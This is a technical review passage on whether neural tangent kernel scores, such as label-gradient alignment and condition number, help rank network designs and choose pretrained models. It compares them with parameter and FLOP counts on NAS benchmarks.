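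Under this inequality, a low α rules out a small ‖g‖²_K, but a high α does not guarantee one. Suppose the target is split equally between two eigenvectors, with gₖ² = ½ for each. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 0.001, α is 50 and ‖g‖²_K is 500. If both eigenvalues are 1, both quantities are 1. The first kernel has the higher alignment score, although the second has a much better bound on test error.

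For more than two classes, Mok and colleagues use a formula from Deshpande, Achille and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning*. It compares the kernel matrix K with a label matrix L, whose entries are 1 for two images of the same class and −1 for two images of different classes:

alignment = Σᵢⱼ (Kᵢⱼ − K̄)(Lᵢⱼ − L̄) / ( ‖K − K̄‖ ‖L − L̄‖ )

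where K̄ and L̄ are the mean entries and the bars in the denominator stand for the Frobenius norm. This is the ordinary correlation between the entries of the two matrices. It lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying the network's output by a constant does not change it.

If there are four images, two from each class, and the kernel value is 3 for each image with itself and 1 for each pair of different images, the alignment is 0.58. It is above zero only because each image counts as being in the same class as itself, an effect that shrinks as the number of images grows. If training raises the value for different images of the same class to 2, the alignment rises to 0.90.

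In the toy model, labels (1, −1) lie along the slower eigenvector, yet with the mean subtracted their normalised alignment is 1, the highest possible. The subtraction removes the part of the kernel that moves both outputs together. That part does not help tell two classes apart, so removing it is sensible for a classifier, but the inequality above does not cover the normalised score. The bound on test error also assumes a fixed kernel, so it does not apply to one that has already adapted to the labels. As with KNAS and NASI, the derivation mainly motivates a score, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

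### Rankings and searches after a few epochs

On NAS-Bench-201, Mok and colleagues repeated their tests after 1, 3, 5 and 10 epochs of training. Alignment was the only score whose correlation with final accuracy improved steadily on all three datasets. The scores that ignore labels remained unreliable even after training.

They then compared 200 designs from each of three levels of final accuracy. In the best group, which averaged 93.60 per cent, alignment rose sharply during the first epochs. It rose slightly in the middle group, which averaged 77.11 per cent, and stayed flat in the worst, which averaged 11.55 per cent. The other scores also changed, but not in a way that separated the groups. This supports the idea that the kernels of good designs adapt to the labels, though the groups differ greatly in accuracy. A ten-class network with 11.55 per cent accuracy has learned almost nothing,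 and its accuracy after one epoch would probably have shown that too.

In the other search spaces, alignment after one epoch of training had a tau of 0.308 on NAS-Bench-101, 0.357 on NASNet, 0.396 on AmoebaNet, 0.408 on DARTS and 0.416 on ENAS. All five are clearly higher than the initial-kernel scores for the same spaces.

However, alignment has two advantages over the other measures in this comparison, because it uses labels and is computed after some training. Labels alone may account for much of the gain. Park and colleagues used NTK regression, which also uses labels, on untrained networks and obtained a tau of 0.315 on NAS-Bench-101, about the same as alignment achieves after an epoch of training.

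Mok and colleagues also used alignment as the only score in two kinds of search. The random search draws 100 designs and picks the one with the highest alignment. The evolutionary search keeps a small pool of designs, repeatedly makes a modified copy of the one with the highest alignment, and discards the oldest. The table gives test accuracies on NAS-Bench-201 in per cent and the compute each search used, with the three datasets in the same order for both.

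| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 | Search cost (thousand GPU seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full training | 93.63 | 71.28 | 44.88 | 216 / 460 / 1,000 |
| Random, alignment after 3 epochs | 93.64 | 69.77 | 45.03 | 3.6 / 5 / 10.1 |
| Random, alignment after 5 epochs | 94.03 | 71.56 | 46.30 | 5.4 / 7 / 15 |
| Evolutionary, full training | 93.72 | 72.12 | 45.01 | 216 / 460 / 1,000 |
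| Evolutionary, alignment after 3 epochs | 94.30 | 71.18 | 45.30 | 3.6 / 3.6 / 3.6 |
| Evolutionary, alignment after 5 epochs | 93.94 | 72.42 | 45.17 | 5.4 / 5.4 / 5.4 |

The best result on CIFAR-10, 94.30 per cent, is only 0.07 points below the best design in the space. Three of the four alignment searches beat the plain ResNet on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120. But the differences between rows are small and not very consistent. Two more epochs of training improved the random search's results on every dataset, but improved the evolutionary search's results only on CIFAR-100 and made them slightly worse on the other two.

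On all three datasets, the random search that used alignment after five epochs even beat the one that used full training. This lead probably reflects a luckier draw of designs rather than a better score. Full training measures almost exactly what the search is meant to maximise, so no early score should do much better on the same 100 designs.

Random searches of 500 designs in other spaces showed clearer differences. On NAS-Bench-101, the design chosen by alignment after three epochs had 92.57 per cent accuracy. Choosing by the initial kernel gave 90.81 per cent with the condition number, 89.17 with the Frobenius norm and 88.05 with the mean entry. Most designs in that benchmark exceed 90 per cent, so choosing by the Frobenius norm or mean entry was worse than taking a typical design. In the four NDS spaces, designs chosen by alignment had accuracies between 93.26 and 94.35 per cent, and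 those chosen by the initial scores had accuracies between 84.71 and 92.52.

### Early accuracy at the same cost

A search that trains its candidates, even briefly, can also measure their accuracy, so the obvious alternative to alignment after five epochs is validation accuracy at the same point.

The saving in computation comes from shorter training, as most of it did with KNAS. On CIFAR-10, random search using alignment after five epochs was exactly 40 times faster than random search with the full 200 epochs of training, and a search using accuracy after five epochs would be just as fast.

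Measuring the kernel adds little computation to training. A batch of 256 images with ten outputs requires 2,560 gradients, about 5 per cent of the roughly 50,000 in one epoch on CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy requires no gradients, so anyone who computes alignment for a set of partly trained designs could also compute their early accuracy with almost no extra computation, and see which of the two measures ranks the designs better.

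No one appears to have published a comparison of alignment with validation accuracy after the same number of epochs. Mok and colleagues compared alignment with initial-kernel scores and with complete search methods.

The closest evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who compared how well short training and the NNGP kernel of untrained networks find good designs. For each method, they took the ten highest-scoring designs from each random set of 10,000 NAS-Bench-101 designs and recorded the best true accuracy among the ten. By this measure, the kernel was no better than four epochs of training and worse than twelve. The kernel needs less computation than short training, but it loses that advantage if the program has to train the network before measuring the kernel.

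In *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?*, White, Zela and colleagues (2021) ran the kind of test that would settle the matter, but they did not include a kernel score. They compared 31 ways of predicting accuracy in four search spaces, under 154 combinations of preparation time and time per design. The 31 included validation accuracy after early stopping, the sum of the training losses so far, and SNIP, GraSP and the length of the loss gradient, which Shu and colleagues later related to the size of the kernel. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, only seven of the 31 had the highest tau for at least one combination. White and colleagues also found that combining predictors of different types worked substantially better than using any single one. Alignment might therefore be worth computing alongside early accuracy, even if it is the weaker predictor.

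Other researchers use early training as a baseline or as the measure itself. *FEAR* (2021), which proposes a faster way to rank partly trained networks, describes training for fewer epochs as the most natural baseline and reports that zero-cost scores become unreliable across datasets and as networks train. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026), in which a language model designs new networks, judges each design by its validation accuracy after one epoch. The paper argues that zero-cost scores are indirect and leave much of the variation in final accuracy unexplained, while early accuracy measures learning on the task itself. But early accuracy can also underrate some networks, such as the slow-starting designs with few residual connections that the NNGP score also ranked too low.

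A search can also train only some of its candidates. In *CoRA-NAS*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first rank the whole space by combining five zero-cost scores, none of them a property of the NTK. They then train about 6.4 per cent of the designs for a few epochs, estimate their final accuracy from the early learning curves, and use the errors in the first ranking to correct it for the remaining designs. On NAS-Bench-201, the ranking had a Spearman's rho of 0.927 before any training, and the correction raised it to 0.946.

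On current evidence, alignment measured after a little training is a better predictor than scores computed from the initial kernel. It is still unclear whether computing a kernel is worthwhile once training has begun.

### Choosing among pretrained image models

If someone else has already trained the network, its kernel can be measured without further training. A common way to build a classifier for a small dataset is to fine-tune a pretrained network, which means continuing its training on the new images. Many pretrained networks are available, and fine-tuning all of them to find the best takes a lot of computation. The kernel at the pretrained weights could help with the choice. This kernel is also more likely to remain valid, since fine-tuning tends to leave the weights close to where they started.

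Deshpande and colleagues at Amazon Web Services developed label-gradient alignment to choose a pretrained network for a new task. They collected 30 networks of two designs, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-169, trained on eight large collections including food, aerial photographs, landmarks and ImageNet. The target tasks ranged from pet breeds to defects in magnetic tiles. For some tasks, only a few of the 30 networks did better than the usual choice, one pretrained on ImageNet, so picking at random was a poor strategy. The gains were larger with only 5 or 20 training images per class.

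The score has two versions, each tested with at most 25 images per class. The gradient version uses only the gradients for the last convolutional layer, which it compresses to 10,000 numbers by random projection. The feature version replaces the gradients with the activations just before the final classification layer.

The argument for using features starts from the gradient for a layer's weights, which is the product of the layer's input features and a signal that comes back from the later layers. If these two factors are uncorrelated, yᵀKy becomes a weighted sum over layers of how strongly each layer's features correlate with the labels. Like the NNGP kernel, the feature version still measures the last layer's part of the NTK.

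With either version, Deshpande and colleagues needed fewer than 7 trials on average to reach the best of the 30 networks, compared with 15.5 for trying them in random order. Of all the methods they tested, the feature version had the highest rank correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning. LEEP, an existing method that does not use a kernel, did about as well at finding good networks. It measures how well a network's outputs for its original classes predict the new labels.

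The table gives the computing time for the full target datasets, as a multiple of the time needed to fine-tune one ResNet-101.

| | Scoring all 30 networks | Fine-tuning the top three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient version | 8.65 | 3.89 | 12.54 |
| Feature version | 0.41 | 5.15 | 5.56 |
| LEEP | 0.02 | 5.01 | 5.03 |
| Fine-tuning all 30 | – | – | 48.17 |

All three methods take far less time than fine-tuning every network. The gradient version is the closest to the full kernel, but it takes more than twice as long in total as the other two and has no clear advantage in accuracy. With 20 images per class, scoring the networks by gradients took 15.26 times as long as one fine-tuning run. For pretrained image networks, then, the kernel was useful mainly as the motivation for a simpler score based on features.

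### Does the kernel stand still when a language model is fine-tuned?

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a fixed kernel describes the fine-tuning of language models on 14 tasks. It often did when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, which resembles what the model learned in pretraining, but this did not hold for every task.

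*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but hardly changes in direction, with the cosine similarity between the initial and later kernels staying above 0.99. This change looks much smaller than the rapid changes that Mok and colleagues saw in networks trained from scratch, but the two measures are not equivalent. Cosine similarity does not subtract the mean, so a large component shared by all entries can hide a change in the rest. Suppose one kernel groups four images into two pairs, with entries of 11 within a pair and 10 otherwise, and a second kernel uses the same values but different pairs. The cosine similarity between the kernels is 0.998, although the correlation between their entries is zero.

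Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, instead make the kernel description more accurate by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. They prove a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearised version, and test the penalty on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, a moderate penalty reduced the gap from 1.47 to 1.12 and accuracy barely changed, from 79.67 to 79.57 per cent. On SST-2, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive, the gap fell from 2.79 to 2.30 and accuracy from 91.6 to 91.2 per cent.

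They then asked whether the condition number at the pretrained weights could predict the result of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to some of them. Computing the kernel for the added parameters from 32 examples took 33 to 245 seconds, while ten epochs of fine-tuning took 187 to 46,096 seconds.

Measuring the kernel could help decide which layers to adapt for a given task, but the results are mixed. On SST-2, accuracy fell as the condition number rose across four options, from 83.60 per cent at 451 to 82.68 per cent at 6,792. On two larger collections of reviews, Yelp and IMDb, the condition number varied more than a hundredfold between options, but accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points, so there was almost no difference to predict.

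Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that the score is unreliable when the type and number of trained parameters change. They consider it fairer to compare tasks with these held fixed. With one fixed choice of layers, the condition number correctly ranked the four datasets by loss after fine-tuning. But predicting which task is harder is a different problem from choosing a model or a set of layers.

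The score may also not measure evenness. The smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, so the researchers added a constant of 0.0001 to both eigenvalues before dividing. The score therefore depends mostly on the largest eigenvalue, and a low score means a small kernel. KNAS and NASI, by contrast, treat a larger kernel as better, at least up to a limit. The 2026 paper's own bounds on training error also fall as the eigenvalues rise.

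### Choosing a language model from a learning curve

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LENSLLM*, use the kernel to choose which language model to fine-tune. Their method fits a curve to each model's test loss for different amounts of training data, and then uses the curve to predict the loss on the full dataset. The curve is

L(D) = B / (F + D^β) + E

where D is the number of training examples and B, β and E are fitted to the model and task. When D is small, F dominates the denominator and extra data makes little difference. When D is large, the loss above its minimum E falls roughly as a power of D.

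The kernel enters through F, the squared error that would remain after t steps of training with a fixed kernel:

F = ‖ e^(−ηKt) (f₀ − y) ‖²

To collect the points for the curve, the program fine-tunes each model on a dataset, records the test loss and the kernel, halves the dataset at random and repeats. It stops when a new point is too far from the fitted trend.

With the other values fixed, a larger F lowers the predicted loss. The predicted loss would therefore be lower for a model whose kernel predicts slower learning, the opposite of what the theory suggests. The number of steps t is also fitted to the data, so F can take a wide range of values for the same kernel. F seems to act more as a flexible offset in the curve than as a prediction from the kernel.

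Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 14 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, including versions of OPT, T5, BART and GPT-2. The table shows the correlation, as a percentage, between predicted and actual performance on FLAN (a collection of instructions), WikiText (encyclopedia text) and Gigaword (news headlines). The rectified scaling law, an earlier method, fits a similar curve without the kernel. SubTuning fine-tunes each model on part of the data.

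| | FLAN | WikiText | Gigaword |
|---|---|---|---|
| LensLLM | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.8 |
| Rectified scaling law | 75.2 | 80.3 | 83.5 |
| SubTuning | 70.5 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Model size | −29.8 | 38.0 | −27.4 |
| Accuracy without fine-tuning | −12.8 | 6.1 | −53.2 |

The curve-fitting methods are far better than choosing by size or by performance before fine-tuning. Only the comparison with the rectified scaling law bears on the kernel, and there the gain is two to three points. With only 14 models, a correlation of 80 per cent has a sampling error of about 10 points. There was a gain on all three datasets, which is mildly encouraging, but the models were the same each time. LensLLM predicted the losses themselves much more accurately, with typical errors of 0.017 to 0.036 compared with 0.087 to 0.150.

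The researchers also report a relative accuracy of 88 to 91 per cent, where 100 means choosing the best model and 0 the worst. But a weak predictor can also score highly on this measure, as choosing models by their accuracy without fine-tuning scored 82 to 84 per cent despite its poor correlations.

LensLLM used 77 to 89 per cent less computation than fine-tuning every model on all the data. That figure includes only the training operations, not those needed to compute kernels for models with billions of parameters.

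## Do kernel rankings beat counting parameters?

The simplest score for a network design is its number of parameters. Another is the number of arithmetic operations the network needs to process one input (FLOPs). Computing either takes almost no time and requires no data, gradients or random weights. A kernel score is worth computing only if it ranks designs better than these counts or captures information they don't. On NAS-Bench-201, where kernel scores have done best, most of them rank designs slightly less accurately than the parameter count does.

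### How tracking size can look like predicting accuracy

Suppose a search space has twelve designs in three sizes, and each design's score is its parameter count in millions plus a small term unrelated to accuracy.

| Parameters | Accuracies (per cent) | Scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 88, 87, 86, 85 | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.4 |
| 2 million | 92, 91, 90, 89 | 2.3, 2.2, 2.1, 2.4 |
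| 3 million | 96, 95, 94, 93 | 3.3, 3.2, 3.1, 3.4 |

The twelve designs form 66 pairs. The score correctly orders all 48 pairs that differ in size, but it orders nine of the 18 equal-size pairs correctly and nine incorrectly. Tau is therefore (57 − 9)/66, or 0.73, and Spearman's rho is 0.87. Both would count as excellent for a zero-cost proxy. But among designs of equal size tau is 0, and a search for the highest score would pick the worst of the four large networks.

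NAS-Bench-201 resembles this example. Of the five operations allowed on each connection, only the 3×3 and 1×1 convolutions have parameters, so a design's size depends on how many of each it contains, not on where they are. The 15,625 designs therefore have only 28 different sizes, and about 9 per cent of all pairs have the same parameter count. Parameter count still has a tau of 0.52 to 0.58 with accuracy, depending on the dataset.

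### The comparison on NAS-Bench-201

In *AZ-NAS* (2024), Lee and Ham ran the published code of nine earlier training-free methods on every design in the benchmark. For TE-NAS, they used both of its scores, not the condition number alone. They also drew five random samples of 3,000 designs and recorded the accuracy of the design that each method ranked first in each sample. The table gives some of their results. AZ-NAS is their own method.

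| | Tau, CIFAR-10 | Tau, CIFAR-100 | Tau, ImageNet-16-120 | Accuracy of chosen design, CIFAR-100 (per cent) | Time per design (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.578 | 0.552 | 0.520 | 70.63 | – |
| FLOPs | 0.578 | 0.551 | 0.517 | 70.63 | – |
| Length of the loss gradient | 0.357 | 0.350 | 0.304 | 62.95 | 28.8 |
| TE-NAS | 0.536 | 0.535 | 0.492 | 67.87 | 1,311.8 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.741 | 0.723 | 0.710 | 70.75 | 42.7 |

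TE-NAS has only a slightly lower tau than the parameter count on all three datasets, but the designs it chose were nearly three percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-100. It takes 1.3 seconds to score a design, or 5.7 hours for the whole benchmark, compared with 11 minutes for AZ-NAS. *InTrain* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists almost the same correlations for TE-NAS (0.536, 0.537 and 0.523) and higher ones for FLOPs (0.623, 0.586 and 0.545).

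TE-NAS did better in its original form, which prunes a large network instead of ranking finished designs, but its lead over the parameter count was still small. Li, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search*, looked up the NAS-Bench-201 design with the most parameters, which has a 3×3 convolution on every connection. Its accuracy is 71.11 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 41.44 per cent on ImageNet-16-120. The TE-NAS search took 26 minutes and averaged 71.24 and 42.38 per cent, which is 0.13 and 0.94 points higher.

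Measures of kernel size correlate less strongly with accuracy than the parameter count does. On CIFAR-10, Shu and colleagues' measure M had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with accuracy, and their tuned combination of M, the condition number and a target size reached 0.70. The parameter count reached 0.75 in Lee and Ham's data and needs no tuning. Very large kernels are also a poor sign. Li and colleagues report that the design with the largest loss gradient, whose size tracks M almost exactly, had an accuracy of only 60.02 per cent on CIFAR-100. This supports NASI's penalty on kernels above a certain size.

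One published figure does favour the kernel over parameter count. The extended TE-NAS study reported a tau of −0.59 for the condition number alone, slightly stronger than the parameter count's. The original paper reported −0.42, so the result depends heavily on how the kernel is computed.

The advantage of counting parameters is clearer on NAS-Bench-101. Zhou and colleagues report a tau of 0.43 for parameters and 0.44 for FLOPs. Mok and colleagues found a tau of 0.094 for the kernel's condition number, no detectable correlation for two measures of the kernel's size, and 0.308 for label-gradient alignment after an epoch of training. The two teams used different samples of designs, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

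Speed is also a weaker argument for the kernel than it seems. ICLR Blog Track's *A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (2022) points out that someone still has to train the chosen network. In the DARTS space, training takes about 1.2 GPU days. The search takes 0.05 GPU days with TE-NAS and 0.3 with P-DARTS, so TE-NAS reduces the total from 1.5 to 1.25. Even a search that took no time would make the whole process only 1.25 times as fast as with P-DARTS.

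### What the large benchmark studies measured

Three broad studies of performance predictors appeared in 2021 and 2022, and none of them tested a score computed from the NTK.

White and colleagues included six zero-cost proxies among their 31 predictors, but no count of parameters or operations. On NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201, two of the six beat every predictor that learned from fully trained designs, even when 30 hours were spent training those designs. None of the six did well in the much larger DARTS space.

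The ICLR Blog Track study added the missing baselines by comparing the same six proxies with parameter count and FLOPs on 12 combinations of search space and task. FLOPs had the best average rank, but the margin was slight, as all eight scores had average ranks between 4.0 and 5.5. The study describes TE-NAS and NASI but did not run them.

It also found that the baselines can fail completely. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, parameter count had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with accuracy across designs from NAS-Bench-201. When the researchers projected the same images onto a hemisphere with random rotations and retrained the designs, the correlation was −0.002. The designs' sizes hadn't changed, so the drop came from changes in how they ranked by accuracy. Larger networks are often better on the standard benchmarks, but this doesn't hold for every dataset.

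*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) made the broadest comparison, testing 13 proxies on 28 tasks. FLOPs and nwot, a score that measures how differently a network's ReLU units respond to different inputs, had the highest rank correlations overall. The researchers left out TE-NAS and NASI on the grounds that both need a trained network containing all the candidates. That reason seems mistaken, because both methods build such a network but neither trains it, and Lee and Ham later computed the TE-NAS scores for individual designs without building one.

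The scores in these studies that come closest to the kernel are the length of the loss gradient, SNIP and GraSP, all of which Shu and colleagues related to the kernel's size. SNIP and GraSP did well on NAS-Bench-201, but on the other benchmarks, parameter and FLOP counts beat them on average. This is indirect evidence against using kernel size as a score, but it is not evidence for or against using the condition number.

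Krishnakumar and colleagues also measured how closely each proxy follows the number of parameters. In the DARTS space, the linear correlation was 0.95 for nwot and 0.99 for Zen-score, which measures how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.47 with size, so these two proxies largely duplicate the parameter count but take more computation. The gradient scores followed size less closely, at 0.51 for the gradient length, 0.50 for SNIP and 0.24 for GraSP, but they also predicted accuracy less well.

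To find out how much of a proxy's success comes from such a bias, Krishnakumar and colleagues divided the score f by the biased quantity b plus a constant:

f′ = f / (b + C)

A small C removes much of the bias, and a large one leaves the ranking almost unchanged. For nwot in the DARTS space, b was the number of convolutions minus the number of pooling operations, which is closely related to size because pooling has no parameters. With C chosen to remove the bias entirely, nwot's correlation with accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.03. Accurate designs do contain more convolutions, so this correction also removed real information, but nwot held almost no other information about accuracy. For another proxy, SynFlow, a partial correction on CIFAR-100 raised the correlation from 0.68 to 0.71, and a complete one lowered it to 0.64.

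Applying this test to the condition number would show whether it predicts anything beyond size. None of the three studies did so.

### Choosing among networks of similar cost

A designer usually wants the best network within a limit on size or computation. The counts are then much less useful for choosing between designs, because many designs reach the limit.

Li and colleagues reviewed a dozen proxies, including the condition number, and concluded that none consistently beats the counts across whole benchmarks. The same was true for 200 convolutional networks and 100 vision transformers trained on ImageNet. They explain that the parameter count succeeds because it reflects two properties of a network. More parameters let a network represent more complex functions, and since the designs in these benchmarks have similar depths, a larger network is usually also wider and easier to train. Most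 proxies measure only one of these properties.

When they then looked only at the most accurate 5 per cent of designs, nearly all the correlations fell sharply, including those of the counts. Zen-score was an exception on NAS-Bench-201, but no proxy ranked the best designs well. In the example with twelve designs, correlation also falls sharply when the comparison is restricted to the largest four.

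The most favourable result for the kernel comes from their search on the full ImageNet collection for the best design that needs at most 600 million operations, in a space of networks built for mobile phones. For each proxy, they ran an evolutionary search of up to 10,000 steps and trained the highest-scoring design for 150 epochs. The table gives averages over three runs. One-shot search trains a single large network that contains all the candidates and uses it to compare them.

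| | ImageNet accuracy (per cent) | Search cost (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot search | 74.39 | 200 |
| Condition number | 73.63 | 37 |
| FLOPs | 73.08 | 1.5 |
| Parameters | 72.87 | 0.03 |
| Length of the loss gradient | 71.46 | 8.9 |

The condition number did best of the eight training-free scores. Under a cap on operations, a search for the most FLOPs finds some design close to the cap, so the condition number's lead of 0.55 points over FLOPs suggests that it can distinguish among designs with similar operation counts. The lead is small, though, and Li and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs. When they used the same networks to detect objects in photographs, FLOPs did slightly better, with an average precision of 0.28 against 0.27. The search with the condition number also took about 25 times as long as the one with FLOPs.

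The parameter count can do much worse when operations are capped. Lee and Ham quote an earlier result in which choosing by parameters, at about 450 million operations (FLOPs), gave an ImageNet accuracy of 63.5 per cent, while their own method reached 78.6 per cent. A convolution applies the same parameters at every position in the image, so wide layers near the end of a network, where few positions remain, add many parameters but few operations. A search that rewards parameters and limits operations will tend to put too much of the network there. FLOPs and parameters rank designs almost identically in NAS-Bench-201, but they aren't interchangeable elsewhere.

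### Ranking methods since 2024

Newer training-free methods beat the counts more clearly, without using the NTK. The table gives Spearman's rho on NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10 for each method, and for FLOPs and any NTK score in the same study.

| | New method | FLOPs | NTK score among the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AZ-NAS (2024) | 0.913 | 0.753 | TE-NAS, 0.731 |
| WRCor (2025) | 0.812 | 0.730 | none |
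| InTrain (2026) | 0.857 | 0.799 | TE-NAS, 0.722 |

AZ-NAS includes FLOPs as one of four scores. The other three measure how evenly a network's features vary in different directions, whether this evenness increases from block to block, and how close each block comes to passing gradients back without enlarging or shrinking them. TE-NAS adds the ranks of its scores, but AZ-NAS adds the logarithms of the ranks, so a bad rank on any one score lowers the total more. Suppose there are 100 designs and rank 100 is the best. A design ranked 100 on one score and 10 on another ties with a design ranked 55 on both if the ranks are added. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ranks, which puts the second design ahead because 55 × 55 is about three times 100 × 10. Switching from ranks to their logarithms, with no other change, raised tau on CIFAR-10 from 0.697 to 0.741.

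Of these methods, WRCor (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation*) is the most similar to the NTK. It passes a batch of images through an untrained network and measures how strongly different images' activations correlate in each layer. It does the same for the gradients with respect to those activations, adds up all the correlation matrices with more weight on later layers, and takes the logarithm of the determinant. The score is high if the network responds differently to different images. A fully connected layer's contribution to the NTK is the product of two similar quantities, the inner product of two inputs' features and the inner product of their backward signals. WRCor thus uses much the same quantities, but it normalises them and adds them instead of multiplying.

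The score also increases with the number of activation layers, because each one adds another matrix to the sum. In NAS-Bench-201 every convolution has its own ReLU, so part of WRCor's success may again come from counting convolutions. On NAS-Bench-101, WRCor did slightly worse than the total length of the network's initial weight vectors, which measures little besides size.

InTrain multiplies two quantities. The first is the participation ratio of each layer's features, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along different directions. It is 2 for two equal variances and close to 1 if one is far larger than the other. The second measures how evenly the gradient is spread within each part of the network. Zhou and colleagues sum this over the parameters instead of averaging it, so it tends to increase with network size. They don't compare designs of equal size, but InTrain's tau of 0.56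 on NAS-Bench-101 is well above the 0.44 for FLOPs, so it probably captures more than size.

Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns*, build on the other half of TE-NAS, the count of on-off patterns. They record which images switch each unit on, and count the distinct patterns across units. The older count uses one pattern per image, so it cannot exceed the number of images. The new count can far exceed that number, so it can separate networks that would all reach the older maximum. They report a Spearman correlation of 0.93 for convolutional networks in the DARTS space and 0.71 for small language models. They acknowledge that such scores favour large networks, and when searching, they multiply their score by a bell-shaped function of the parameter count, centred on the size the user wants.

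CoRA-NAS, which has a correlation of 0.927, also does not use the kernel. In this line of work, the NTK now appears mainly as a baseline, in the form of TE-NAS.

### Is it enough to discard the poor designs?

Golikov and colleagues' survey offers a reply to such comparisons, which is that a proxy only has to rule out poor designs so that a search can spend its training time on the rest. If so, the fall in correlation among the top 5 per cent would matter little.

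How well this works depends on the overall correlation. As a rough guide, suppose that scores and accuracies follow a joint bell curve, and that a filter keeps the higher-scoring half of the designs. With a tau of 0.54, as for TE-NAS on NAS-Bench-201, a design more accurate than 99 per cent of the others passes the filter more than 99 per cent of the time. With the condition number's tau of 0.094 on NAS-Bench-101, it passes 64 per cent of the time, not much better than the 50 per cent of a random cut. With the parameter count's tau of 0.43, it passes 97 per cent of the time. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the differences are large enough to be informative.

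The argument for filtering designs with a kernel is therefore sound for NAS-Bench-201 and weak for NAS-Bench-101. On both benchmarks, counting parameters filters at least as well and takes almost no computation. The best direct evidence for filtering with a kernel is Park and colleagues' experiment on NAS-Bench-101, where keeping the top 30 per cent of designs worked but keeping the top 10 per cent did not. However, they used the NNGP kernel, not the NTK.

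To be useful as a filter, the NTK has to reject designs that the counts would keep. It can do this in extreme cases, such as a NAS-Bench-201 cell with "no connection" on all three edges out of its input and 3×3 convolutions on the other three. This cell has more parameters than 90 per cent of the designs in the benchmark, but no signal gets through. Every image produces the same output and the same gradients, so the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is zero and the condition number is infinite. But cells like this are rare, and a program can recognise them from the wiring diagram alone.

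There is some indirect evidence that kernel scores can help detect milder failures, which are harder to spot. Lee and Ham's trainability score, which like the condition number concerns how well a network can learn, predicts poorly by itself, with a tau of 0.349 on CIFAR-10. But adding it to FLOPs and the evenness of the features raised tau from 0.674 to 0.731 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.601 to 0.708 on ImageNet-16-120. A score that predicts less well than the parameter count can therefore still improve a ranking that already accounts for size. Krishnakumar and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model to predict accuracy from 100 fully trained designs. On CIFAR-100, its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.640 with the true accuracies when it was given only a description of each design, and 0.908 when it was also given the 13 proxies.

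Neither experiment included the condition number. NAS-Bench-201 would allow a simple test, because its designs have only 28 distinct parameter counts and their accuracies are public. Ranking designs with the same parameter count by condition number would require no training, and any correlation with accuracy could not come from counting parameters.

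## Do trained networks generalise as their kernels do?

Kernel theory can predict the test error of regression with a fixed kernel quite accurately, but this helps in choosing a network only if the trained network generalises similarly, and under ordinary training it often does not. Convolutional networks typically improve more with extra data than their initial kernels do, and their kernels keep changing during training. Kernels could still rank designs correctly even if their predictions of test error were all wrong, but there is less evidence on this.

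### How quickly error falls with more data

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared learning curves instead of accuracies at a single dataset size, because the size can determine which of two models is more accurate. They trained a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large collection of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. They also trained two fixed-kernel models on the same images, one with the network's initial kernel and one with the infinite-width kernel.

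All three models used the squared loss, the 1/√width scaling and the same optimiser settings, and training stopped at the point of lowest test error. With infinitely wide layers the three would have been equivalent, so the comparison isolates the effect of finite width. The researchers then fitted each learning curve with

error = A (1/n + α)^β

where n is the number of training images and α allows the curve to level off. While α is small compared with 1/n, the error falls in proportion to n^(−β). The table gives the fitted exponents β and what they imply in that range.

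| | Exponent | Error left after 10 times the data | Error left after 100 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 49% | 24% | 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 61% | 37% | 26 times |
| Initial empirical NTK | 0.185 | 65% | 43% | 42 times |

If all three had an error of 10 per cent with 1,000 images, then with 100,000 images the network's error would be 2.4 per cent and the two kernels' errors would be 3.7 and 4.3 per cent. The ratio of the infinite-width kernel's error to the network's grows by 24 per cent with each tenfold increase in data. A kernel that looks like a good substitute for the network on a small dataset may therefore not be one on a large dataset.

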